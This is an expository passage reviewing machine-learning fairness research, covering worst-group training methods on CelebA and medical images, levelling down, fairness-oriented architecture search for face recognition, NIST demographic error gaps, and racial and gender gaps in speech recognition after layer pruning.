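Idrissi and colleagues tried a cruder method, discarding photographs until every group was as small as the smallest. On CelebA, this leaves 1,387 photographs per group, or 5,548 in all, about 3% of the training set. They compared this method with several others, running each chosen combination of settings five times.

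| Method | Group labels in training? | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% |
| Equal weight for blond and not blond | No | 82.9% |
| Equal weight for each group | Yes | 84.3% |
| Equal group sizes, by discarding data | Yes | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% |

The last three rows differ by no more than the variation between runs. Discarding data was also about seven times faster than group DRO across the four datasets tested. Group DRO was clearly ahead only on MultiNLI, where it beat the next method by 8.4 points.

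The most surprising result is plain ERM's worst-group accuracy of 79.7%, which Sagawa and colleagues had measured at 47.8% or less. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. Searching thoroughly for good ERM settings removed much of group DRO's apparent advantage on CelebA. When they chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

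### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks trained with ERM learn better features than their worst-group accuracy suggests. The early layers of a network turn a picture into features, and the last layer weighs those features to classify it. On Waterbirds, an ERM network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had evidently learned what the birds look like, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

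Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps a trained model's early layers and replaces the last one with a new layer trained on a small set of fresh examples, with equal numbers from each group. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 91.3%. Group DRO achieved similar results, 88.9% and 92.9%, but DFR needs group labels only for the small set. Training the new layer takes only minutes because it is a simple linear model.

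DFR can only use features that the network has learned. In one artificial test, the top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom half a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network did not learn to recognise the vehicles well enough for a new last layer to correct its predictions.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared DFR with group DRO on much smaller training sets, mostly of 800 examples. Group DRO generally corrected more of the problem, probably because it can change every layer, but it took longer to train and reduced accuracy for the majority groups on one dataset.

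### Doing without group labels

Many companies have no record of their users' gender or race, so researchers have looked for methods that work without group labels. Just Train Twice, from the table above, first trains a network briefly with ERM and collects the examples that network misclassifies. The method relies on these being mostly people for whom the shortcut fails, such as blond men. It then trains a second network on data in which those examples are repeated many times.

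Results for Just Train Twice have been uneven. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1%, while Idrissi and colleagues got 75.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs. The method also still needs group labels in the validation set to choose its settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), which proposes a way to find groups automatically, compares its method with eight others. Only three of the eight use no group labels, and one of those is ERM.

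Work on the problem continues because large gaps remain. In the CivilComments task, a model has to spot toxic online comments, some of which mention a religion, race or gender. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists ERM's accuracy on this task as 85.4% on average and 63.7% for the worst group.

### Medical images and other faces

The case for special training methods is weaker on medical images. For *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models on ten datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. They compared ERM with ten other methods, including group DRO, and measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. No method was significantly better than ERM in its results for the worst-served group, the gap between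 groups or its results for everyone together.

Their test compares the methods' rankings across datasets, so it could miss small improvements. Still, a plausible reason for the result is that each method targets one problem, such as a shortage of examples or a spurious feature, while medical data often have several at once, including wrong labels.

Zong and colleagues did improve results by changing how they chose among ERM models. They first kept only the Pareto-optimal models, meaning those that no other model beat for one group without doing worse for another. From these they took the model with the highest AUC for its worst-served group. That group did significantly better than when they chose by overall AUC, and overall AUC did not fall significantly. This agrees with what Idrissi and colleagues found on CelebA. Choosing a model this way takes little extra work for a hospital that already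 trains several models and knows its patients' groups.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar comparison on seven datasets, two of them medical, with settings tuned for every method. Group DRO was better than a well-tuned ERM for both groups on only one dataset. On another it helped the worse-served group but hurt the other, and on the remaining five it was worse for both. DFR was worse than ERM for both groups on three datasets.

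These results are compatible with the original experiment. On CelebA, Tan and colleagues classified wavy hair and compared women with men, and neither group was nearly as rare as blond men. They also found that many methods improved on ERM on Waterbirds but struggled on datasets with real demographic groups. Group DRO seems to work best when a strong shortcut fails for a small group that the designers can identify. The blond-hair task fits that description much better than many real problems do.

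The most reliable method that Tan and colleagues tried was RandAugment, which was not designed for fairness. It randomly distorts the training pictures to add variety. By their count, it did better than ERM for both groups on all seven datasets, but the gap widened on five of them because the better-served group gained more.

Other recent gains in medicine have been modest. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) tested two remedies in the software that turns scanner data into images for a diagnostic model. The better one reduced bias between the sexes by a median of 16.5%.

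### Levelling down

Anyone who measured only the gap would have rejected RandAugment on five datasets where it made neither group worse off. The same measure can also reward levelling down, which means narrowing the gap by making the better-served group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that common fairness methods routinely do this, and illustrates it with a lung cancer screening example that uses invented numbers.

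Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B will develop cancer. The original model flags 90 of those in A and 60 of those in B. Its designers lower the threshold for B, which finds 15 more cases but also causes more false alarms. They decide that any further false alarms would be unacceptable, but they can still close the rest of the gap by raising the threshold for A.

| | Found in A | Found in B | Gap | Lower of the two | Cancers missed |
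|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Lower threshold for B | 90 | 75 | 15 | 75 | 35 |
| Also a higher threshold for A | 75 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 50 |

The last step misses 15 more cancers in A and finds none in B, but it gives the model a perfect score for equality.

Fairness software tends to take that step because it usually looks for the most accurate model that meets an equality condition. Changing the decisions where the model is least sure reduces accuracy least, since many of them were wrong anyway. Both groups have such cases, so the software raises one group's rate and lowers the other's until the rates are equal. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and saw this pattern in both. They could not tell whether the losses were necessary to help the other group. Developers who report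 only the gap between groups, as is usual, would not notice the losses.

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of fairness methods on large networks using CelebA and found that most of them lowered accuracy for both men and women. The reason is much the same as for group DRO's first failure: a network that fits every training photograph has no gap in its training errors, so a penalty on that gap has nothing to correct. The gap on new photographs can still shrink if the method makes the network worse, since a classifier that guesses at random is equally accurate for every group. Zietlow and colleagues got better results by generating synthetic faces for whichever group was doing worst. With four groups and 160,000 photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, while average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

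Levelling down also happens outside the laboratory. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers adverts so that the people who see an advert more closely match its intended audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system reduced disparities by the settlement's measures, but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities.

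*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces the levelling-down objection to the moral philosophers Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp. If equality were all that mattered, a city could improve matters by abolishing public housing so that nobody had any. Few egalitarians accept this, because most also care how well off people are. A defender of levelling down could reply that equality brings other benefits, such as less stigma or envy, though in a cancer clinic these would have to outweigh 15 missed cancers. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such benefits could justify levelling down in principle, but think fairness researchers rarely collect the evidence to show that they do.

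Zong and colleagues distinguish diagnosis from rationing. Finding a tumour in one patient does not prevent a doctor from finding one in another, so a hospital should aim for the best results it can get for the worst-served group. Intensive care beds are limited, and giving more to one group leaves fewer for another, so a hospital allocating them should consider the gap between groups itself.

A worst-group objective does not reward levelling down, but it does not penalise it either. It scores the screening models by the "lower of the two" column, where the second and third tie at 75 even though the third has a higher threshold for A. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) breaks the tie by considering only Pareto-optimal models, which rules out the third. Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to set a minimum acceptable rate for every group, such as finding at least 75% of cancers, and to avoid making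 any group worse off merely to match another.

The two approaches can also measure harm differently. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that worst-group methods usually measure it by accuracy or loss, whereas a minimum rate can be set for whatever matters most, such as detecting cancers. Worst-group accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight.

A good objective does not guarantee a good model, as shown by the five datasets on which group DRO was worse for both groups. Optimising for the worst-off group can also sacrifice too much accuracy for the other groups when one group's cases are harder. Suppose blurry scans mean that no model can get below a 30% error rate for B, while the best possible rate for A is 5%. Group DRO would raise A's error rate from 5% to 25% to lower B's from 31% to 30%. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) describes several alternatives,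 including minimax regret, which compares each group's error rate with the best possible rate for that group. By that standard the trade is bad, since it leaves A 20 points above its best rate to lower B's rate by one point. But minimax regret treats B's 30% as fixed, even though the hospital might be able to lower it by buying a better scanner.

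## Face recognition and the search for a fairer network architecture

The remedies for the hair-colour classifier changed only how the network was trained. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) argue that bias in face recognition comes from the network architectures themselves. They think engineers are wrong to pick the most accurate architecture and then try to correct its bias, so they ran an automated search for one that was accurate and fair from the outset.

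Errors in face recognition can put people in jail. In *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, that followed a false match in the United States by March 2026. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The police arrested him without corroborating evidence, so the software was only part of the failure.

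Face recognition systems do two tasks. Verification compares two pictures, such as a new photo of a traveller and their passport photo, and decides whether they show the same person. Identification compares one picture with a gallery to find the best match. In both tasks, a network called the backbone turns each picture into a list of numbers called features, and the system treats pictures with similar features as showing the same person. During training, a component called the head computes the loss, which is high when the features fail to tell people apart.

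### Comparing 29 architectures

Dooley and colleagues studied identification by training 29 existing architectures on CelebA, the source of the hair-colour task, and on VGGFace2, a larger collection with over 3.1 million pictures of 9,131 people. They used subsets with equal numbers of men and women, so a shortage of women could not explain any gap. The labels record perceived gender, not how people describe themselves.

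Each architecture was trained with 9 to 13 combinations of hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, for a total of 355 training runs. The hyperparameters varied were the head (ArcFace, CosFace or MagFace), the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the weights, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

To score a model, they took each test picture and looked for the closest other picture in feature space. If it showed somebody else, they counted an error. They also gave each picture a rank, the number of pictures of other people that were closer than the right person's. A rank of 0 means a correct match. Rank disparity is the difference between the average ranks for men and women:

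rank disparity = | (1/n_men) Σ rank(x) over men − (1/n_women) Σ rank(x) over women |

Rank disparity, a common measure in face identification, can disagree with a comparison of error rates. It is the difference between two groups' average ranks, where a photo's rank is the number of wrong faces the system places ahead of the right one. Suppose a system misidentifies 3 of 100 men, each with a rank of 10, and 3 of 100 women, each with a rank of 100. The average ranks are 0.3 and 3.0, so the disparity is 2.7 although the error rates are equal. If the system instead misidentifies 10 of the women, each with a rank of 3, their average rank is also 0.3. The disparity is then zero, although the system misidentifies women more than three times as often as men. The measure is therefore better suited to a detective who reads down a long list of candidates than to a system that acts only on the top match.

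Among models with an error below 30%, accuracy was a poor guide to fairness. The correlation between error and rank disparity was 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2, where 1 would mean that they rise together perfectly. However, these correlations include many models that fail on a quarter of pictures, which few people would deploy. Among the most accurate models, low error went with low disparity on VGGFace2 but not on CelebA, though only three CelebA models had an error below 5%.

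### How the search worked

The Dual Path Network (DPN), an existing architecture, had the lowest error and was Pareto-optimal on both datasets, so Dooley and colleagues built their search around it. A DPN stacks many copies of one block, which applies three operations in a row. The search varied the operations within the block but kept the stacked structure. Each operation was a convolution, which combines the values in a small window that moves across the picture. The window could measure 1×1, 3×3 or 5×5, and a step that rescales the values could come before the convolution, after it or not at all. This gives nine options for each operation, and therefore 9³ = 729 possible blocks.

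The search also chose one of the three heads, one of three optimisers and a learning rate from a continuous range. Nobody could train every combination, so the researchers used SMAC3, a program that learns from each trial which combination to try next:

1. Propose a block, head, optimiser and learning rate.
2. Train the network for 25 passes through the data, then measure its error and rank disparity on validation pictures.
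3. Drop the less promising half of the candidates, train the rest for longer, and repeat until the survivors have had 100 passes.
4. Update a statistical model that predicts how well untried combinations will do, and use it to make the next proposals.

To compare candidates on two objectives at once, the program used a method called ParEGO, which merges them into one score. With error E and rank disparity D rescaled to similar ranges, and a weight λ between 0 and 1, the score to minimise is

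max(λE, (1 − λ)D) + 0.05 × (λE + (1 − λ)D)

The first term depends only on the worse of the two weighted results, so a very low error rate cannot make up for a very large disparity. The program varies λ during the search to find some models that favour accuracy and others that favour fairness.

The project took 88,493 graphics-card hours, or about ten years on a single card. It produced three new networks on CelebA and one on VGGFace2. The digits in each network's name are the options, numbered from 0 to 8, chosen for its three operations, so SMAC_680 uses options 6, 8 and 0. Dooley and colleagues retrained these networks and the best existing models with three seeds each. Some existing models, such as VoVNet, varied a good deal between seeds, so part of the spread among the original 355 runs was probably due to chance.

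### The new networks against three other remedies

The researchers compared their networks with three remedies from earlier work. Label flipping deliberately mislabels some training pictures from the better-served group. Angular margins make the network separate people in the worse-served group more widely. SensitiveNets uses adversarial training to remove gender information from a trained network's features. The table gives error, followed by rank disparity, on CelebA.

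| Remedy | SMAC_000 | SMAC_010 | SMAC_680 | ArcFace (existing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25%; 2.18 | 4.14%; 2.27 | 3.22%; 1.96 | 11.30%; 4.60 |
| Label flipping | 5.20%; 0.03 | 12.27%; 5.46 | 12.42%; 4.50 | 13.56%; 2.70 |
| Angular margins | 3.45%; 2.28 | 4.50%; 2.50 | 3.80%; 4.16 | 9.90%; 5.60 |
| SensitiveNets | 3.45%; 2.18 | 3.99%; 2.12 | 3.29%; 2.09 | 9.10%; 3.00 |

Without a remedy, SMAC_680 had a lower error and a smaller disparity than ArcFace had with any remedy. The size of the error reduction is uncertain because Dooley and colleagues give two error figures for ArcFace on CelebA, 11.30% in the comparison with other remedies and 4.35% elsewhere, with their own training pipeline. The best new network reduces error by about eight percentage points against the first figure, but by about one point against the second.

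In the table, adding label flipping to SMAC_000 cut its disparity to 0.03, which Dooley and colleagues present as a 98.9% improvement, but also raised its error from 3.25% to 5.20%. Label flipping gives the network wrong labels for the group it serves better, so the improvement looks like levelling down. The method was also unreliable, pushing the error above 12% and more than doubling the disparity on the other two new networks.

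The results on VGGFace2 were much closer. SMAC_301 had an error of 3.66% and a disparity of 0.23, while the ordinary DPN had 3.56% and 0.27. (The appendix gives DPN's error as 3.98%, which would make SMAC_301 better on both measures.) The difference in disparity is 0.04 of one place in the ranking. SMAC_301 was still much less accurate for one gender, with an error rate at least one and a half times the rate for the other. Each of the three remedies made the ordinary DPN worse on both error and disparity, which supports the complaint that such corrections achieve little in face recognition.

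### Race, age and traces of gender

The search used only gender, so Dooley and colleagues checked whether its benefits extended to race and age. On RFW, a set of faces labelled by race, they compared new and existing networks on accuracy and five measures of the gap between racial groups. For three of the five measures, the new networks trained on CelebA had both higher accuracy and a smaller gap than all the existing networks. The new network trained on VGGFace2 did so for two. For the remaining measures, the new networks were only Pareto-optimal, meaning that an existing network could still be fairer or more accurate, but not both.

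For age, the gap was the largest difference in accuracy between any two of four age groups in another dataset. SMAC_301 had a gap of 18.8 points and an overall accuracy of 80.0%. The existing networks trained on the same data had gaps of 21.1 to 28.9 points, and the most accurate of them reached 71.9%. SMAC_301 is a clear improvement, though its gap is still large.

These tests reused the trained weights. They show that the finished models work well on new pictures and new groups, but not that the same architecture would be fair if trained on different data. The two searches selected different blocks for the two datasets, so a company with its own photographs might have to run its own search.

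To find out why SMAC_301 was fairer, the researchers used probes, which are small classifiers that predict gender from a network's internal features. On ordinary DPNs, the probes were 86% to 91% accurate at the last layer and 94% to 95% accurate at the layer before it. On SMAC_301, they were only 70% and 68% accurate. SMAC_301 apparently learned to recognise individuals while storing less information about gender. But its rank disparity was only slightly smaller than DPN's, so the large drop in gender information may not be the main reason it was fairer.

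### Architecture or hyperparameters?

The paper's main claim is about architecture, but its search changed architecture and hyperparameters together. This was sensible because the two interact. On CelebA, for instance, one existing architecture did best with the ArcFace head and another with MagFace or CosFace. As a result, the final comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of hyperparameters.

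The new networks had an advantage in their settings. The search could adjust the learning rate freely, while each existing architecture got only its published default and one standard rate for each optimiser. Two of the three configurations that Dooley and colleagues describe in detail use the SGD optimiser with learning rates of about 0.28 and 0.32, roughly three times the standard 0.1. All three use the CosFace head. An ordinary DPN might have done nearly as well with these settings, and a new block might have done worse with the standard ones, but Dooley and colleagues report neither experiment.

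The winning blocks also have little in common. Going by the paper's numbering of the options, SMAC_000 and SMAC_010 contain only 1×1 convolutions, which process a single point at a time, while SMAC_680 has two 5×5 convolutions. Yet the three networks' disparities all lie between 1.96 and 2.27, so the choice of block may matter less than what the networks share, which includes the rest of the DPN design and perhaps the head.

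The first experiment is better evidence for an effect of architecture, since the architectures were trained with the same heads, optimisers and standard learning rates and still showed different disparities. Dooley and colleagues also cite earlier work in which untrained networks, with random weights, showed biases much like those of trained ones. The untrained networks' biases cannot have come from training data, but they could have come from the test pictures. If women's hair and make-up vary more from one photograph to the next than men's do, even a crude comparison of pictures will match women less reliably. The paper's experiments therefore don't fully support its claim that bias is "inherent to neural network architectures".

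### Searches on skin diseases and census records

*The Larger The Fairer?* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presented an architecture search for fairness in February of that year, before Dooley and colleagues released the one they describe as the first. The earlier search looked for networks that could recognise five skin diseases and were small enough to run on a portable device. It rewarded accuracy and penalised the gap in accuracy between pictures of light and dark skin. It found a network with a gap of 19.7 points, compared with 23.3 for MobileNetV2, a popular small network. The new network was also slightly more accurate overall and less than a fifth of the size.

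The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest, because the test set probably contained just 81 pictures of dark skin. All the accuracies given for dark skin are multiples of 1/81. The new network would then have got 50 of the pictures right and MobileNetV2 47. For each of the five existing small networks tested, adding more pictures of dark skin to the training data narrowed the gap by more than switching to the new network did. Training the new network on the extra pictures gave the smallest gap of all, 13.7 points.

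Larger networks tended to be fairer in this study of skin images. The pattern may not hold for other kinds of images, since Dooley and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's size and its fairness in face recognition.

In a follow-up, *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset*, Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating the factors by comparing versions with different remedies applied.

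| Version | Accuracy | Gap between light and dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MobileNetV2 | 81.1% | 23.3 points |
| MobileNetV2 with a fairer loss | 81.3% | 21.1 points |
| MobileNetV2 with a fairer loss and more balanced data | 82.1% | 15.3 points |
| Searched architecture only | 84.1% | 17.6 points |
| All three | 84.2% | 15.1 points |

Searching for an architecture narrowed the gap by almost six points on its own. After the researchers had changed the loss and the data, the search added two points of accuracy but barely improved fairness. Little of the initial reduction came from searching for fairness, because ResNet-50, a standard and much larger network, had a gap of 18.6 points in the 2022 study without any search. When the 2024 search gave fairness more weight, the gap fell to 7.8 points. Compared with the version that favoured accuracy, accuracy on dark skin rose from 69.2% to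 71.8%, but accuracy on light skin fell from 84.4% to 79.6%.

Other work on faces also finds that bias seldom depends on architecture alone. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) studied software that detects people holding up a photograph or mask to fool a camera. It found that a transformer, a network that relates every part of a picture to every other part, was both fairer and more accurate than older methods. But the transformer's developers had also pretrained it on a large and varied set of images. When the researchers trained a small transformer from scratch, its error rate was 3.3 times as high for one ethnic group as for another. For networks that read facial expressions, *Faces of Fairness* (2025) likewise concludes that better architectures cannot remove bias without more varied and balanced data.

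Das and Dooley (2023), in *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS*, applied the method to tabular data, including criminal records and census data on income. They first tried 100 random combinations of architecture and settings for each type of network and averaged each over six seeds. Some choices changed the gap in selection rates by as much as 0.40, where the largest possible gap is 1. They then searched twice, once for accuracy alone and once for both accuracy and fairness. Searching for accuracy alone sometimes found slightly more accurate models, but these were much less fair. This agrees with the face study, but the two studies share an author, so it is not an independent replication. The tabular study also varied layer sizes and learning rates together, which leaves the question about architecture open.

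### Removing one part of a student model

One way to find out whether part of a network causes a gap between groups is to remove that part and retrain the network. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, an audit of four networks that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Learning software uses such predictions to decide what a student should practise and when to move on.

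Their main dataset, Eedi, contains 15.9 million answers to maths questions from 118,971 students. They compared students eligible for free school meals or similar support, a common sign of poverty in Britain, with students who were not. They measured the gap between the groups with ABROCA, the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which is zero if the curves coincide. A ROC curve shows what share of true cases a model finds at each false positive rate.

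| Network | Overall AUC | Socioeconomic gap (ABROCA) |
|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 |
| AKT without Rasch embeddings | 0.766 | 0.018 |

AKT was the most accurate network and had the largest gap. Its Rasch embeddings store a difficulty value for each question, so the network can distinguish a hard question on fractions from an easy one. Removing them eliminated both the accuracy gain and the extra gap. The extra gap, 0.005 more than DKT's, is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Dang and colleagues compared the networks on the same students and found a 95% confidence interval of 0.0025 to 0.0068 for the difference. The gap barely changed when they retrained both networks with three seeds. Reweighing and adversarial training did not narrow the gap in any run that preserved accuracy.

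AUC was 2.3 points lower for poorer students than for other students under AKT, and 1.8 points lower under the other networks. Since AKT raised overall AUC by at least four points, it almost certainly improved predictions for poorer students too, though by less than for their classmates. Dang and colleagues suggest returning to an older architecture as one possible response to a failed audit. Here, that would narrow the gap by half a point but make predictions worse for both groups.

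It is also debatable whether the Rasch embeddings count as architecture. The other three networks receive the skill a question tests but not the identity of the question, so adding the embeddings gives AKT new information, much like adding a feature. DKT, DKVMN and SAKT have quite different architectures (DKT reads the answers in sequence, DKVMN keeps an external memory and SAKT uses attention, the central operation of transformers), yet with the same inputs they had the same gap to three decimal places. Taken alone, that comparison is evidence against the idea that architecture drives bias.

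Higher accuracy does not always come with a larger gap. On a second dataset, from the Open University, AKT was no more accurate than the other networks, and its gender gap of 0.019 was close to their 0.015 to 0.018. Gender gaps on Eedi were tiny for all four networks. A school that changes its software would still need to check the groups and subjects it teaches. Even within Eedi, the gap on the worst maths topic was 0.122, although small samples exaggerate such figures.

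### Gaps in commercial systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit. In 2019 NIST reported that the most equitable algorithms for searching a gallery of faces were also among the most accurate. Buyers may therefore not have to choose between fairness and accuracy, but some systems still have large gaps between groups.

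*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the NIST scientist who runs these tests, gives results for one recent algorithm, at one threshold, on pairs of different men aged 20 to 35. A false match means the algorithm judges the two men to be the same person.

| Both men born in | False matches |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
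| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The algorithm mistook one Ghanaian man for another about 15 times as often as it mistook one Polish man for another. Other algorithms will have different gaps, but *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that demographic gaps persisted in the latest round of verification tests even as the leading algorithms changed.

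According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the causes of differences between groups depend on the type of error. Failures to match two pictures of the same person come largely from poor pictures, such as underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people or those taken with a camera set at the wrong height. False match rates differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, because an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs from one group. This can happen when the training data includes too few people from that group. The tests treat each algorithm as a black box, so they cannot separate the effects of the data from those of the architecture.

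Grother's figures measure a gap between groups that much fairness research leaves out. A border agency or police force normally applies one threshold to everybody. As *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) points out, most studies still report accuracy with a separate threshold for each group, which can hide this kind of gap. Rank disparity uses no threshold and assumes that the right person is in the gallery. In a police search the culprit may not be there, and the closest match is then always an innocent person. Whether the system reports that person depends on the threshold, so a system with no rank disparity could still report innocent people from one group far more often than from another.

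## Speech recognition after pruning

Engineers who compress a large network usually check only its overall accuracy, which can hide harm to one group. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from a speech recognition system and found that the first cut slightly reduced errors overall but increased them for Black speakers.

Kolluri and colleagues measured errors by word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Speech recognition was less accurate for Black speakers even before pruning. They cite a 2020 test of five commercial systems in which the average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

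### Removing two layers at a time

The system has three parts. A speech encoder, OpenAI's Whisper, turns sound into features. A small network called the projector merges every five consecutive time steps and converts them into a form that a language model can read. The language model, Qwen2.5-3B, then writes the transcript. The researchers left the encoder's and the language model's weights as they were and trained only the projector, as follows:

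1. Train a projector for the full encoder.
2. Remove the encoder's top two layers, the last ones the sound passes through.
3. Train a new projector from scratch for the shorter encoder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, testing each version, until eight layers are gone.

Each version is therefore a complete system that a company could release. The projectors were trained on 100 hours of English from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. The main test used Fair-Speech, which contains 26,417 voice-assistant commands read by people who reported their ethnicity, gender, age and socioeconomic status. Training and pruning used no information about these groups. The table shows the results for the largest encoder, which has 32 layers. The last column divides the WER gap between Black and Asian speakers by the overall WER.

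| Layers removed | Overall WER | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Gap (points) | Ratio | Gap ÷ overall WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 | 1.99 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 | 2.15 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 | 2.10 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 42.8% | 22.2% | 20.6 | 1.93 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 | 1.92 | 0.65 |

Almost all of the overall improvement at the first cut came from Native American speakers, whose WER fell from 21.5% to 19.0%. WER barely changed for all other speakers combined, because small gains for several groups offset the rise for Black speakers. An engineer who checked only the overall figure would have missed that rise and might have released the pruned system.

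The rise for Black speakers is less certain than its p-value of .009 suggests. The significance test resampled recordings, but Fair-Speech has only 593 speakers, and errors tend to be similar across one person's recordings. Each version also came from a single training run, so chance may explain part of a 0.9-point change. With the smaller encoders, the harm was easy to see in overall WER, which rose after the first cut by 2.3 points with the 24-layer encoder and by 10.8 points with the 12-layer one.

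Removing more layers reduced accuracy so much that the later rows are useful mainly as a test of what pruning does. With eight layers removed, the large encoder has 24 left, as many as the unpruned medium encoder. The medium system's WER was 20.4% overall and 27.0% for Black speakers, both lower than the large system's after even the first cut.

### Did the gap widen?

Kolluri and colleagues conclude that pruning amplifies the racial disparity, because the gap between Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points. The ratio and the normalised gap in the last two columns rose at the first pruning step, but hardly changed overall after eight layers were removed. The gap in points grew because errors nearly doubled for both groups, rising by a factor of 1.87 for Black speakers and 1.93 for Asian speakers.

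The ratio can fall even when a system gets worse for both groups. After the smallest encoder lost eight of its 12 layers, the ratio fell from 2.03 to 1.13, but the system had become useless to both groups, with a WER of 103.6% for Black speakers and 91.9% for Asian speakers (added words can push WER above 100%). The ratio also depends on whether one counts errors or successes. If 100% minus WER roughly measures the words a system gets right, the large system lost 15% of its score for Asian speakers (from 86% to 74%) and a third for Black speakers (from 73% to 49%).

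The gap in points is the better measure for someone who has to correct a transcript, since every extra error takes time to fix. Pruning eight layers added about 24 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 13 for Asian speakers. But a growing gap alone doesn't show that pruning especially harms one group, and here the stable ratio is evidence against that.

The study describes the gaps between groups inconsistently. It calls the racial gap amplified, the gap between poor and affluent speakers unchanged, and the accent gap on Common Voice not clearly wider, yet all three grew in points and none grew much relative to overall errors.

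| Comparison | Gap before pruning | Gap after eight layers | Gap ÷ overall WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian speakers | 13.5 | 24.5 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| Low and affluent socioeconomic status | 5.9 | 7.2 | 0.27 to 0.19 |
| Indian or South Asian and US accents (Common Voice) | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.39 to 0.37 |
| Men and women | 3.3 | 11.1 | 0.15 to 0.30 |

The gender gap is the exception. Men had a higher word error rate (WER) than women, and the gap grew about twice as fast as errors overall, so it is better evidence of amplification than the racial gap in the paper's title figure. The age gap narrowed because accuracy fell least for speakers over 45, who started with the highest WER.

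Unlike on Fair-Speech, overall WER on Common Voice rose at the first cut, from 12.1% to 13.0%, so the overall figure showed the loss of accuracy. In Dutch, Belgian speakers had 1.1 to 1.3 times the WER of speakers from the Netherlands at every depth, with no clear trend. The Danish system was too inaccurate, and its data too sparse, to compare groups.

### Repairing the system with LoRA

Engineers often try to recover lost accuracy with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to a network without changing its original weights. Adding these matrices to the language model reduced overall WER from 21.6% to 17.7% with the full encoder, and from 37.6% to 33.0% with eight of its layers removed.

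LoRA helped some groups more than others. With eight layers removed, it reduced WER by 4.3 points for Asian speakers but only 1.7 for Black speakers, so the gap between them grew from 24.5 to 27.1 points and the ratio rose from 1.92 to 2.22. With the full encoder, WER fell slightly more for Black speakers (2.8 points against 2.6), but the ratio still rose. Kolluri and colleagues write that LoRA helped every group at every depth, but their figures show that WER rose slightly for Native Hawaiian speakers with the full encoder, from 13.4% to 13.8%. With LoRA, the first cut also raised overall WER from 17.7% to 18.9%, an increase that was not visible without it.

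### Other ways of compressing speech models

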